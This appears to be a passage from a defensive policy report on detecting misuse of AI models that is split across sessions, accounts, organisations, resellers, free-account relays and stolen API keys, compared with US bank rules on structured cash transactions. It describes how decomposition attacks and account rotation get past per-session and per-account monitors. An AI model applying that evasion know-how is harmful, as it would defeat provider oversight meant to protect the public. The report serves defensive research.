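Rewriting hid 12 attacks from the model that read one session at a time. Reading the full log recovered five of those 12, but missed six that the single-session model had caught. The harmless messages around an attack seem to have made the whole log look routine. The buffer did best on the rewritten attacks, which supports keeping a small selection of evidence for each user, though 26 attacks are too few to be conclusive.

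The model receives each scenario in the benchmark as an already complete log, even when the attacker claims different identities in different sessions. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a provider can link accounts.

*FragBench* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain using real incidents. The researchers rebuilt 24 real cyberattack campaigns as fragments spread over separate sessions and added matching harmless sessions. A judge that read one prompt at a time did little better than chance, because the researchers had deliberately adapted the fragments to get past it. They then trained seven detectors on the pattern of interactions between sessions: four graph neural networks, which learn from the connections between items, and three older machine-learning methods. All seven reached an F1 between 0.88 and 0.96. Since the simpler methods also did well, detection seems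 to depend more on the connections between sessions than on the choice of model. These detectors, too, start from sessions grouped by user.

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and 17 monitor configurations, but it keeps all the pieces of a split task in one conversation, so it does not test tasks split across sessions or accounts. It does show how well monitors time their flags when no part of the task is hidden from them. The researchers gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. With the false positive rate held to 10 percent, most monitors flagged 78 to 96 percent of the harmful split tasks at some point, but even the best flagged only about half at the right time.

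Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A provider that follows accounts faces the same timing problem over weeks instead of messages. The longer it waits, the more of the attack the user obtains, but if it suspends an account at the first suspicious piece, it acts on evidence that an innocent customer could have produced.

### When the operator changes accounts

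In the example with four components, suppose the operator runs the first two sessions from one account and the third from another. The accounts' records are then 1100 and 0010, and neither reaches the threshold of three. This is a wrong split, because the operator still has three components but no single record contains all of them.

Lowering the threshold to two would catch the first account. Under the assumptions used for the web developer, it would also raise the share of harmless customers flagged after 10 sessions from 0.3 to 4.8 percent. It would still miss the operator of the phishing kit, whose five accounts each obtained one piece.

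Isak and Dressman acknowledge that an operator could evade their detection method by using several accounts, and Brown and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same about theirs. Brown and colleagues reply that rotating accounts costs money, since each new account may need a new payment method or verification, and that stronger identity checks could raise the cost. They add that creating and switching between accounts may leave unusual patterns that a provider can detect. They also cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and countered partly by banning accounts, although they note that Anthropic did not specify how the attackers had distributed their work over identities.

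The argument from cost is weak for a job as small as the phishing kit, since one extra account can defeat a threshold of three. The argument from traces is stronger, but it works only if the provider compares accounts. If five new accounts appear in a row and each goes quiet when the next one starts, each one viewed alone looks like a customer who tried the service and left.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks spread a task over several accounts. One is Brown and colleagues' test of grouping by content. The other, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested ten policies against tasks spread over identities that the service could not link. None of the policies stopped the attacks without blocking too many harmless requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues concluded that a provider needs further help, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for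 new ones.

No experiment here measures how much real misuse stays inside one account. Anthropic's cases include the French advertising agency, which used one account, and the Iranian operator, which used 16 organisations. People who do not expect a provider to compare their sessions have little reason to open a second account. Brown and colleagues (2025) cite the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Misuse is most likely to show up in a per-account record when someone, like this man, works alone and asks for the pieces one after another.

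A shared account causes the opposite error. Suppose three unrelated customers of a reseller use the same account, and each obtains a different one of the four components. Magnet combines their sessions into 1110 and flags the account, although no customer has more than one component.

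## When should a whole organisation be treated as one customer?

Treating an organisation as one customer works well when the people and programs in it share an employer and a job. It works badly when the organisation gives outsiders access to the model, because the provider then combines requests from unrelated people. This happened on a small scale with the reseller account that looked like one user with three phishing components, but some business customers serve many thousands of users.

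### The layers of business access

A company that buys access to a model signs a contract and gets an organisation account, which holds its billing and settings. It can usually divide the organisation into projects, for instance one per product, and create API keys for the programs that send requests. If one of those programs is a public app, its users form a further layer, and they may have no account with the AI provider.

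| Layer | What the provider learns by adding up at this layer |
|---|---|
| Contract | What one legal customer does across all its organisation accounts |
| Organisation | What its staff, programs and app users do together |
| Project | What one product or team does |
| API key | What one program does, or a thief who has copied its key |
| End user | What one person does inside the customer's app, if the customer passes on an identifier |

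If the operator of the phishing kit had registered one organisation and given each of the five pieces its own API key, each key's record would show one harmless job, and the organisation's record would show the whole kit. The provider would not have to use cards or devices to infer that the keys were linked, because they would already share an organisation. The same is true of a firm that gives each piece of a job to a different employee.

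At the invented rate used earlier, 0.2 weak flags a month for each harmless account, an app with 20,000 users would produce about 4,000 flags a month, while the operator with ten accounts produces 22. A provider that ranks organisations by total flags would therefore investigate the app first. Ranking by flags per user would put the operator first, at 2.2 against 0.2, but the provider would need to know how many users the app has. Neither ranking would reveal a single misuser inside the app, because combining so many users dilutes the evidence against any one of them.

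### Identifiers for end users

The provider needs the developer's help to find that person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a unique string for each user to that user's requests. Developers create the string by hashing a username or email address, which hides the original. Neither company generally requires these identifiers, but Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* notes that they let Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely.

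OpenAI may first hold back a user's answer while it runs extra checks, and in a high-confidence case it blocks that user's identifier from its models. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a user blocked by mistake needs the developer to issue a new one. A user blocked for actual misuse could return the same way.

Many developers reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several AI companies. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, requests without an end-user identifier share one account-level identity when they reach the AI provider, so a block that one person triggers can affect the developer's whole account. Vercel's gateway passes identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it also passes the identifier when a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock runs the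 model.

These identifiers have their own wrong splits and merges:

- OpenAI and Vercel both suggest sending a session ID for visitors who have not signed in, so one visitor who returns five times may look like five people.
- Someone who uses two apps will usually have a different identifier in each, unless both developers happen to hash the same email address in the same way.
- On one of its interfaces, Vercel cuts identifiers longer than 64 characters, so two long ones with the same beginning would become one user.

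A bigger weakness is that the provider relies on the developer to identify users accurately. A developer who runs a misuse operation can assign many identifiers to one person, so a provider should keep a record for the whole organisation even when it receives user identifiers. If hundreds of supposed users of a small app are all working on parts of the same phishing kit, the pattern will be visible only in the organisation's record.

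### Rules for companies that pass access on

AI companies also use contracts to make business customers responsible for people they cannot identify themselves. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, a customer must not let its end users break OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the end users of products built on Claude and to customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, forbid resale without Anthropic's express approval.

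Contracts of this kind do not give the provider the evidence it would need to check compliance. Under the terms Anthropic (2024) published for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic received data on each customer's usage, such as its volume, but not the prompts and answers. The customer had to make reasonable efforts to keep its users within the rules and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. A provider with only usage data might notice a huge distillation campaign from the volume, but it could not recognise a phishing kit, which requires access to the text. Anthropic currently advises Bedrock customers to store prompts and answers in their own storage and evaluate them there.

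OpenAI went further in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that, from November 20, services that let other people use OpenAI's models directly need its review and approval. These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). They must also coordinate enforcement so that a user banned from one service cannot move to another, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site.

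That last duty deals with a wrong split that no single gateway could repair. It will only work if the services can recognise the same person, which they can't do if each service invents its own identifier for each user. 虎嗅网 expects particular trouble for b.ai, a gateway with more than two million users that offers blockchain logins and anonymous payment, and thinks it will have to change thoroughly or give up OpenAI's models.

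The approval rule does not cover a company that only builds a model into its own app's features, so ordinary developers avoid a review. But one bad user can hide among thousands in an app just as in a gateway, so for apps OpenAI still relies on its other policies and on optional identifiers.

### Relays built on free accounts

Providers at least know about approved gateways. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied relays that repackage the free access meant for a company's own website or app and offer it to other programs. They found 513 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, containing 1,588 access paths (routes by which a request reaches a model) to 64 AI services. Ninety-three percent of the projects dated from 2026.

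The software selected or rotated between accounts on 304 of the paths, or 19.1 percent. This lets a relay with several accounts spread its requests across their free allowances. The other 81 percent do not necessarily have one account per person, because several people can use a relay that has only one account. About 36 percent of the paths (569) had login or access controls for the relay's own users. These controls may let the relay's operator tell customers apart, but the AI service records their activity under the relay account used for each request.

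A relay can therefore cause both errors at once. Suppose a relay has ten accounts and 200 customers, and sends each request to an account at random. One customer obtains the four components of the attack in the earlier example through four separate requests. The chance that some account receives at least three of them is 3.7 percent, so a per-account detector with a threshold of three would almost always miss the customer. Each account would also mix the work of many strangers, as the reseller's account did. If the provider worked out that the ten accounts belonged together, it would have all four components in one record, along with everything the other 199 customers had done.

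Grouping the accounts is still worthwhile when the goal is to shut down the relay, because its operator is the one breaking the rules and the number of customers is part of the evidence. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 50 restricted redistribution and 48 restricted account sharing. Only 35 restricted the use of multiple accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. To find a particular misuser among the relay's customers, the provider would have to examine the content of requests, since an operator who is breaking the terms is unlikely to pass on accurate identifiers.

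The 19.1 percent figure describes code and is weak evidence about traffic. It counts a path in a popular project the same as one in a project nobody runs, and ten projects had 89 percent of all the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Rotation also requires the operator to have set up more than one account. The study left out paths that relied only on paid subscriptions or on the interfaces sold to developers, so it does not show how common rotation is among business resellers. It cites an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4 percent of customer sign-ups at AI companies. The proxy networks used for distillation campaigns pool accounts on a much larger scale.

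### When the organisation is the victim

Anthropic describes a case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a victim's AI API keys from the victim's software vendors. They used one key for roughly three weeks against other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on a shop for stolen payment-card records.

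Aggregating by organisation would have mixed all this with the key owner's legitimate work. Banning the organisation would have stopped the thief, but it would also have punished a company that had already suffered a breach. The individual key is a better unit here for both detection and response. For example, if an organisation sends 100,000 requests a day and one of its keys normally sends 100, a thief who adds 300 requests raises the organisation's total by 0.3 percent but quadruples the traffic on that key. A change in how the key is used can be even stronger evidence, such as when a key previously used only to summarise invoices is used to probe other companies' servers.

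OpenAI advises customers to revoke an exposed key promptly and replace it. This cuts off the thief and leaves the rest of the organisation working. But revoking one key may not end the misuse, because the ShinyHunters attackers had stolen more than one. One suspected affiliate also ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. If a thief moves from one company's key to another's, the provider would see two unrelated organisations, each with a good record. The provider would need something that stays the same when the key changes to connect them, such as the thief's device or the card shop the thief is still building.

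A provider can't always tell whether a key was stolen. A customer who has misused the service can claim theft, and accepting every such claim gives misusers an easy excuse. The key's history helps here too, because an abrupt change in one key's use, with requests from new network addresses, fits theft better than months of similar requests spread over all of an organisation's keys.

### Checking who the customer is

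Identity checks do not help against stolen keys, because the thief gets whatever approval the owner has. They are more useful against an operator who registers many organisations.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may require verification for certain models and features. OpenAI may ask a business for its legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, and may compare them with public records. It asks an individual for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Techzine's 2025 article on the plan, *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, reported a looser limit of one organisation per ID every 90 days.

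Anthropic runs similar checks, but only "for a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows an ID.

If each person could verify only one organisation, and every identity in the earlier $5,000 campaign had to be a verified organisation, the operator would have to find 100 people willing to lend their ID for less than $50 each, whereas one person would be enough for the phishing kit. An operator who is content with the models available without verification avoids this cost, because OpenAI lets customers who fail the check keep their existing access.

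Some researchers and governments want such checks to be compulsory. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who a client is. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, but only for customers above a set threshold. The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the owners of companies, and to report those who trained certain large AI models. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department had not issued a final rule by the end of that year.

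The EU's AI Act imposes no general duty on AI companies to verify their customers' identity. Its accompanying voluntary code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard.

The US government has also restricted particular models directly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration pushed OpenAI to give only government-approved entities early access to GPT-5.6, and lifted the restrictions in July. Also in June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These restrictions control who can use one model for a time, but they do not help a provider determine which of its thousands of other customers should be grouped together.

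#### Objections and replies

One objection to identity checks is that they shut out honest people. OpenAI does not accept digital IDs or documents from countries outside its supported list. It does not explain individual decisions, and its staff cannot override a result. In a forum post titled *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complained of being refused even though the ID had passed. This single complaint does not show how often such refusals happen.

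Providers can reduce the harm by keeping basic access open, as OpenAI does, and by offering an appeal. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts ask its staff for a review. It also leaves ID images with Persona, the company that carries out the checks, though Anthropic staff can view them there when necessary. These measures help people who have an ID but run into a problem with the process, though they do little for someone who needs a restricted model and has no acceptable document.

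Shell companies are a more basic problem. A company that exists only on paper can have a genuine registration number and address, so a document check may find nothing wrong. The usual response is to identify the people or firms that own the company. Anthropic already does this for a different purpose. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* excludes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions such as China. EconoTimes reports that an updated policy, in force since November 12, 2026, also covers companies controlled by people or organisations in those regions.

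A firm can control an AI customer without having a majority ownership share when its ownership runs through several companies. If the firm owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the customer, its share of the customer is only 36 percent (60 percent of 60 percent), but it can still control the customer because it has a majority at each step. A provider that groups organisations by who controls them would connect two subsidiaries held this way, while a provider that requires a multiplied stake above 50 percent would not.

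Ownership checks can also mislead, because registers may be out of date and the listed owners may be fronts for somebody else. They can also group unrelated businesses. An investment fund may own a hospital chain and a games studio, for example, and examining their requests together is no more informative than examining those of any two unrelated customers. Shared control is a good reason to examine organisations together, but not to ban one for what another did.

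The remaining objection is cost, because examining documents and tracing owners takes staff time, and a small AI company or cloud reseller has fewer customers over which to spread the expense. Egan and Heim's threshold is one way to limit that expense, and OpenAI and Anthropic similarly check only some customers or uses. But an operator can stay below a spending or computing threshold by registering several smaller customers. The provider then has to combine customers under common control before it applies the threshold, as banks must in some cases for businesses with the same owner.

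## How do anti-money-laundering rules add up split transactions?

Banks faced the problem of split activity long before AI companies did, because somebody hiding a large amount of cash can deposit it a little at a time. The US rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and administered by FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. Banks file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any large cash transaction, however innocent, and a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect something illegal. Splitting cash on purpose to avoid a CTR, known as structuring, is itself a crime.

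### The daily total

A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other cash payment of more than $10,000 (*§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*). It has 15 days to do so (*§ 1010.306 Filing of reports*). Both rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

In 1987 Treasury added a rule against splitting transactions. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they together bring in or take out more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count toward the total.

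The unit of aggregation is therefore a person, either the one who carries the cash or the one who owns it, regardless of which accounts the cash passes through. Suppose a customer called Ana has $11,000 in cash, split into $6,000 and $5,000.

| What happens to the two sums | Must a bank file a CTR? |
|---|---|
| Ana deposits them at two branches on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows she made both deposits |
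| Ana deposits one on Monday and one on Tuesday | No, because each day has its own total |
| Two friends deposit one each on Monday, for Ana | Yes, if the bank knows both deposits are for her |
| Ana deposits one on Saturday and one on Monday | Yes, because a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day |
| Ana deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on Monday | No, because cash in and cash out have separate totals |
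| Ana deposits them at two different banks on Monday | No, because neither bank receives more than $10,000 |

When a bank adds up cash transactions by the person who makes them, the total can include money that belongs to different owners. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) describes an employee who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and later that day $6,000 into the employer's account. If the bank is aware of both deposits, it must file a currency transaction report for $11,000 that names both the employee and the employer.

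Whether a bank adds up split transactions depends largely on what it knows, and banks differ in how much they try to find out. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes banks that record who brings in cash for every transaction, others that start at amounts such as $500, and three large banks that don't record this for transactions below $10,000. A bank of the last kind can still add up deposits to one customer's account, but it will usually miss a courier who pays small sums into several accounts. When the duty to combine transactions depends on knowledge, a bank that collects less information has to combine fewer of them. Similarly, if a law made AI providers combine only the accounts they knew to be linked, a provider that kept no device records would have to combine fewer accounts.

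Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have brought it to about $72,880 by 2023. The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that higher thresholds for both kinds of report were under consideration, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A Senate bill would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), and so would the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). FinCEN has lowered the threshold for certain money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico, which must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*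 (2026).

### Businesses with a common owner

When one person owns several companies, a bank has to decide whether to add their cash transactions together. Under FinCEN's 2012 guidance, the bank starts by presuming that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, and a shared owner alone is not enough reason to combine them.

The bank can set the presumption aside if the businesses do not operate independently. FinCEN's examples of evidence are businesses having the same employees and address, one company's account repeatedly paying another's expenses, or business accounts repeatedly paying the owner's personal bills. The bank bases its decision on information it obtains in the ordinary course of business, and no single fact is decisive.

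In FinCEN's worked example, Companies A and B have the same owner and address and continually mix funds between their accounts. The bank has already concluded that they are not independent. On the same day, an employee of A deposits $6,000 into A's account and an employee of B deposits $5,000 into B's. The bank should report $11,000 and name both companies. If the companies had only shared an owner, the bank would have reported nothing. Once a bank decides that businesses are not independent, it combines their transactions from then on.

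AI providers could apply much the same test to organisations. The equivalent of mixed funds might be one organisation's card being used to pay another's bills, or staff using both organisations' API keys interchangeably. Two companies in an investment fund's portfolio would normally show neither sign, so a provider would keep their totals separate.

The presumption that companies with a common owner are separate protects ordinary owners, but it works less well against careful criminals. An operator can register five shell companies and give each its own address, card and staff accounts, which is enough for them to be treated as separate. This costs more than opening five free accounts, but a bank or provider that adds up the companies' activity only after they mix their affairs may not do so for a long time.

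### Suspicious patterns

A CTR is required only when the daily total exceeds $10,000, so a person could deposit exactly $10,000 every business day, or $50,000 a week, without triggering one.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) can cover transactions split over weeks, because they have no one-day limit. A bank must file one if transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they were designed to evade a reporting rule, among other grounds. It generally must file within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

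Sums just below the threshold do not prove a plan to evade it. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. A shop with steady takings could easily make those deposits, so the bank should look at the customer's history and the nature of the transactions before it concludes anything.

FinCEN and the bank regulators stated in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. They also addressed a misreading of earlier guidance. In 2000, FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many banks came to read this as a duty to review each reported customer again. Banks may now rely on their general monitoring instead,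 if it is reasonably designed. FinCEN said it wanted to stop institutions from spending resources on work that does not give investigators critical information.

### When splitting is an offence

The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* and the eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* both ban structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to evade the reports or helping someone else do so. The amounts can be any size, and the transactions can be spread over several banks and days. If Ana used two days or two banks to avoid a CTR, she committed the offence even though no bank had to file one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *§ 5324*.

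In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the courts considered how much the person must have known. On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at a casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's summary of the case, *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a casino employee told him that casinos and banks had to report cash dealings of more than $10,000. Ratzlaf then went to local banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

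He plainly meant to avoid the reports. But the penalty clause at the time applied only to "willful" violations, so the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) held that the government had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew banks had a duty to report.

Later in 1994, Congress gave the structuring ban its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors therefore no longer have to prove that the defendant knew splitting was a crime. They must still prove that the defendant split the money to avoid a report, so the defendant must have known that such reports existed.

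An AI provider can look for the same kind of evidence. The Iranian operator in Anthropic's case split up the work, rather as Ratzlaf did when he went from bank to bank, and got further than with openly malicious requests. A refusal followed by the same job in pieces is stronger evidence than the pieces alone. It is still weaker than Ratzlaf's conversation with the casino, because people with harmless projects also rephrase and divide their requests after a refusal.

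Splitting a transaction to avoid a report also does not establish that the underlying activity was harmful. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers split large transactions to avoid the form because they dislike giving personal details. Authorities have seized cash under the structuring law from people who had earned it lawfully.

Evasion is easier to prove when the limit is public. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that a higher CTR threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it. If an AI provider keeps its detection threshold secret, operators can't aim just below it, but the provider can also infer little about their purpose when they stay under it.

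### How useful the reports have been

Banks and other institutions filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes, and GAO calculated from this that each one costs roughly $3.40. Some banks put their own cost at $10 to $81 per CTR because staff review many reports by hand.

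GAO found that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5.4 percent of the 167 million CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's portal. That figure excludes use on agencies' internal systems and includes bulk downloads that nobody may have read. Even so, GAO estimated from a survey that 96 percent of agencies with direct access used CTRs between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91 percent considered them important. These findings are consistent if a CTR is mainly an entry in a searchable archive, useful once an investigator already has a name.

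Figures from the IRS, the US tax agency, suggest the same thing. In fiscal year 2025, almost 89 percent of its criminal investigations had a main subject with a related bank report, but only 11.7 percent of investigations began with one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the low share as evidence that the system performs badly. That judgment may be too harsh, since a report can also help an investigation that began elsewhere, for instance by revealing an unknown account. But the 89 percent does not show that reports single out criminals, because it is not compared with the share among similar people who are not under investigation, many of whom own cash businesses and have CTRs too.

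GAO's survey also estimated that 90 percent of agencies could have used SARs if they had not had CTRs, and that 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from judging which patterns are suspicious. The fixed threshold may still help to create those patterns. Many officials told GAO that criminals who try to stay below $10,000 behave in ways that expose them to a SAR. Institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of suspected structuring in SARs each year from 2019 to 2023, though nobody knows how many involved criminals.

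Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut CTRs in fiscal year 2023 by 65 percent. An estimated 76 percent of agencies expected a higher threshold to hurt their work. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject with a CTR under $20,000. Some of those subjects probably also had SARs or larger CTRs, so a higher threshold would not have hidden all of them.

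The figures most relevant to choosing a unit concern CTRs that combine many people. One large bank told GAO of reports that each named more than 750 people and businesses.

| Parties named in the CTR | CTRs filed, 2014–2023 | Share accessed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 164.3 million | 2.3% |
| 6 to 50 | 3.0 million | 4.3% |
| More than 50 | 79,777 | 52.4% |

GAO cautions that the largest reports may look the most valuable simply because they contain more names for a search to match. If each party had a 0.7 percent chance of matching some investigator's search, independently of the others, a report with three parties would have about a 2 percent chance of a match, one with six parties 4 percent, and one with a hundred parties 50 percent. Officials told GAO that the largest reports tend to produce false matches and can combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace.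 An AI provider that ranked clusters by how often they matched a known threat would have the same problems with its largest clusters.

A separate GAO report (2024) found that the government does not collect comprehensive enough data on financial crime to tell whether the whole system reduces crime. GAO also noted that FinCEN's surveys of how useful agencies find its products had response rates of only 2 to 10 percent.

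### Applying the rules to AI

The bank rules keep apart three jobs that an AI provider might be tempted to give to one detector.

| Bank rule | Possible counterpart at an AI provider |
|---|---|
| CTR above a fixed daily total | An automatic internal record when one customer's traffic passes a set volume |
| SAR for a suspicious pattern | An analyst's review of related activity, over any period and any number of accounts |
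| Ban on structuring | A rule against spreading requests over accounts to avoid a refusal, limit or ban |

The fixed total can be crude because a currency transaction report (CTR) is not an accusation and the customer can carry on as before. Banks can therefore file 20 million a year without cutting off the customers involved. An AI provider that suspended every account above a fixed volume would be using an equally crude test for a much more serious decision.

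Exemptions can reduce the number of pointless records. Banks may exempt some customers from CTRs, including companies listed on the major stock exchanges. But representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more work than filing the reports. Bessent said Treasury was also considering how long a bank has known its customer. A provider could similarly set higher limits for a security training firm with a long record.

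The analogy is weakest where the rules rely on adding amounts, because a fake login page and a phishing email can't be summed the way Ana's two deposits add up to exactly $11,000. A limit on the number of messages could catch misuse that involves many of them. But to combine the pieces of a phishing kit, a provider has to count suspicion flags or capabilities. A model assigns both and can be wrong, so the total includes its mistakes.

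The other large difference is how much a bank knows about identity. Before filing a CTR, a bank verifies who is conducting the transaction and collects details such as a name, address and identification number, while an AI provider may have only an email address. The phrase "on behalf of" would be useful for relays and resellers, which send requests for other people much as a courier carries other people's cash. A provider could then keep one total for the relay and another for each customer the relay identified.

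Unlike an AI provider, which has only its own logs, FinCEN also combines reports from different banks in its database. An investigator who searches for Ana may therefore find activity at both of her banks.

Investigators mostly use the bank reports after the event. A bank can accept the cash today and file its CTR up to 15 days later. By that deadline, the phishing operator, who needed one week, would have had the finished kit for eight days.

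## What does a shared payment method show?

An AI provider can often see which card pays for an account. In the phishing kit example, one card paid for accounts 1, 2 and 3. A shared card leads to whoever is paying, who may be the operator but may also be a parent, an employer or someone whose card was stolen.

### Recognising a card without storing its number

Many online businesses have a payment processor handle their customers' card numbers. The processor gives the business a token, which is used to charge the card, and a fingerprint, which is a string that is the same whenever that card number appears. Stripe, a large processor, suggests using the fingerprint to check whether two customers signed up with the same card. According to Stripe's *How can I detect duplicate cards or bank accounts?*, US bank accounts and European direct debits have fingerprints too.

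A payment processor can make a fingerprint by hashing the card number, but someone could recover the number from an ordinary hash by guessing. The first six digits of a 16-digit number identify the issuing bank, so anyone who knows the bank has at most ten billion numbers to try, and a computer can try them quickly. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

Stripe gives the same card a different fingerprint in each business's account, so two AI companies cannot find a common customer by comparing fingerprints. Stripe itself can match cards across businesses. Lin and Wang explain in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Radar, Stripe's fraud tool, uses a card's history on other companies' free trials to judge a new sign-up.

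Fingerprints can also wrongly separate accounts that belong to one customer. Apple Pay and Google Pay may supply a substitute for the card number. Mattilda Payments, another payment platform, notes that a card used through Apple Pay has a different fingerprint from the same card entered by hand. A customer who uses Apple Pay for one account and types in the same card for another may therefore look like two payers.

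### Weaker payment links

Other billing details, such as a shared address, may still connect two accounts that use different cards. But a shared address links the accounts of people in the same household or student residence as readily as it links one operator's accounts.

Sharing an issuing bank is weak evidence by itself that accounts are connected, because a large bank has millions of cardholders. The evidence is stronger when the issuer is small and the purchases come close together. Suppose a service gets 1,000 paid sign-ups a day, and 1 percent of them use cards from one small issuer. That is about one every two and a half hours, so 12 in a single hour would almost certainly have a common cause. The cause could still be innocent, such as a company handing out cards for a staff training day.

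Stripe's *Free trial abuse* also lists prepaid cards and a mismatch between the card's country and the user's location as signs of risk. These signs can make an account look suspicious, but they do not link it to other accounts, and a traveller may produce the same mismatch.

Companies that pay by invoice provide a legal name and often bank account details, which can connect organisations that have the same buyer. Reseller credit is harder to interpret because one company may buy credit and divide it among hundreds of customers. The payment record then identifies the reseller but not the customers who used the credit.

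### Accounts without a visible payer

A shared payment method can't link free accounts, because they have none. The Iranian operator in Anthropic's report used free accounts in 16 organisations, so a search for a shared card would not have connected any of them. Of the 513 relay projects that Hou and colleagues studied, 264 used the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

A provider can collect payment details for more accounts by asking for a card before a free trial. Some people will then sign up repeatedly with different cards. Lin and Wang report that Radar detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials from November 2025 to February 2026. In two months it blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies, which saved them an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs, or about $8 per trial.

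These figures come from the company that sells the tool. Lin and Wang give its accuracy as 90 percent without defining accuracy. If the figure means that nine in ten blocked trials were abusive, about 55,000 honest people lost a trial.

Estimates of how many people open several accounts also vary. Stripe's figure of 7.4 percent of sign-ups covers November 2025 to February 2026, according to Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs. Bakouch puts the share at more than one in six in a later Stripe post, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and both include people who only want another free trial, not to do something as serious as building a phishing kit.

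Fortune (2026) reports that trial abuse raised one startup's cost of winning a customer to $500, and that some startups have ended free trials. Ending trials removes a group of accounts with no payer, but also makes honest customers harder to attract.

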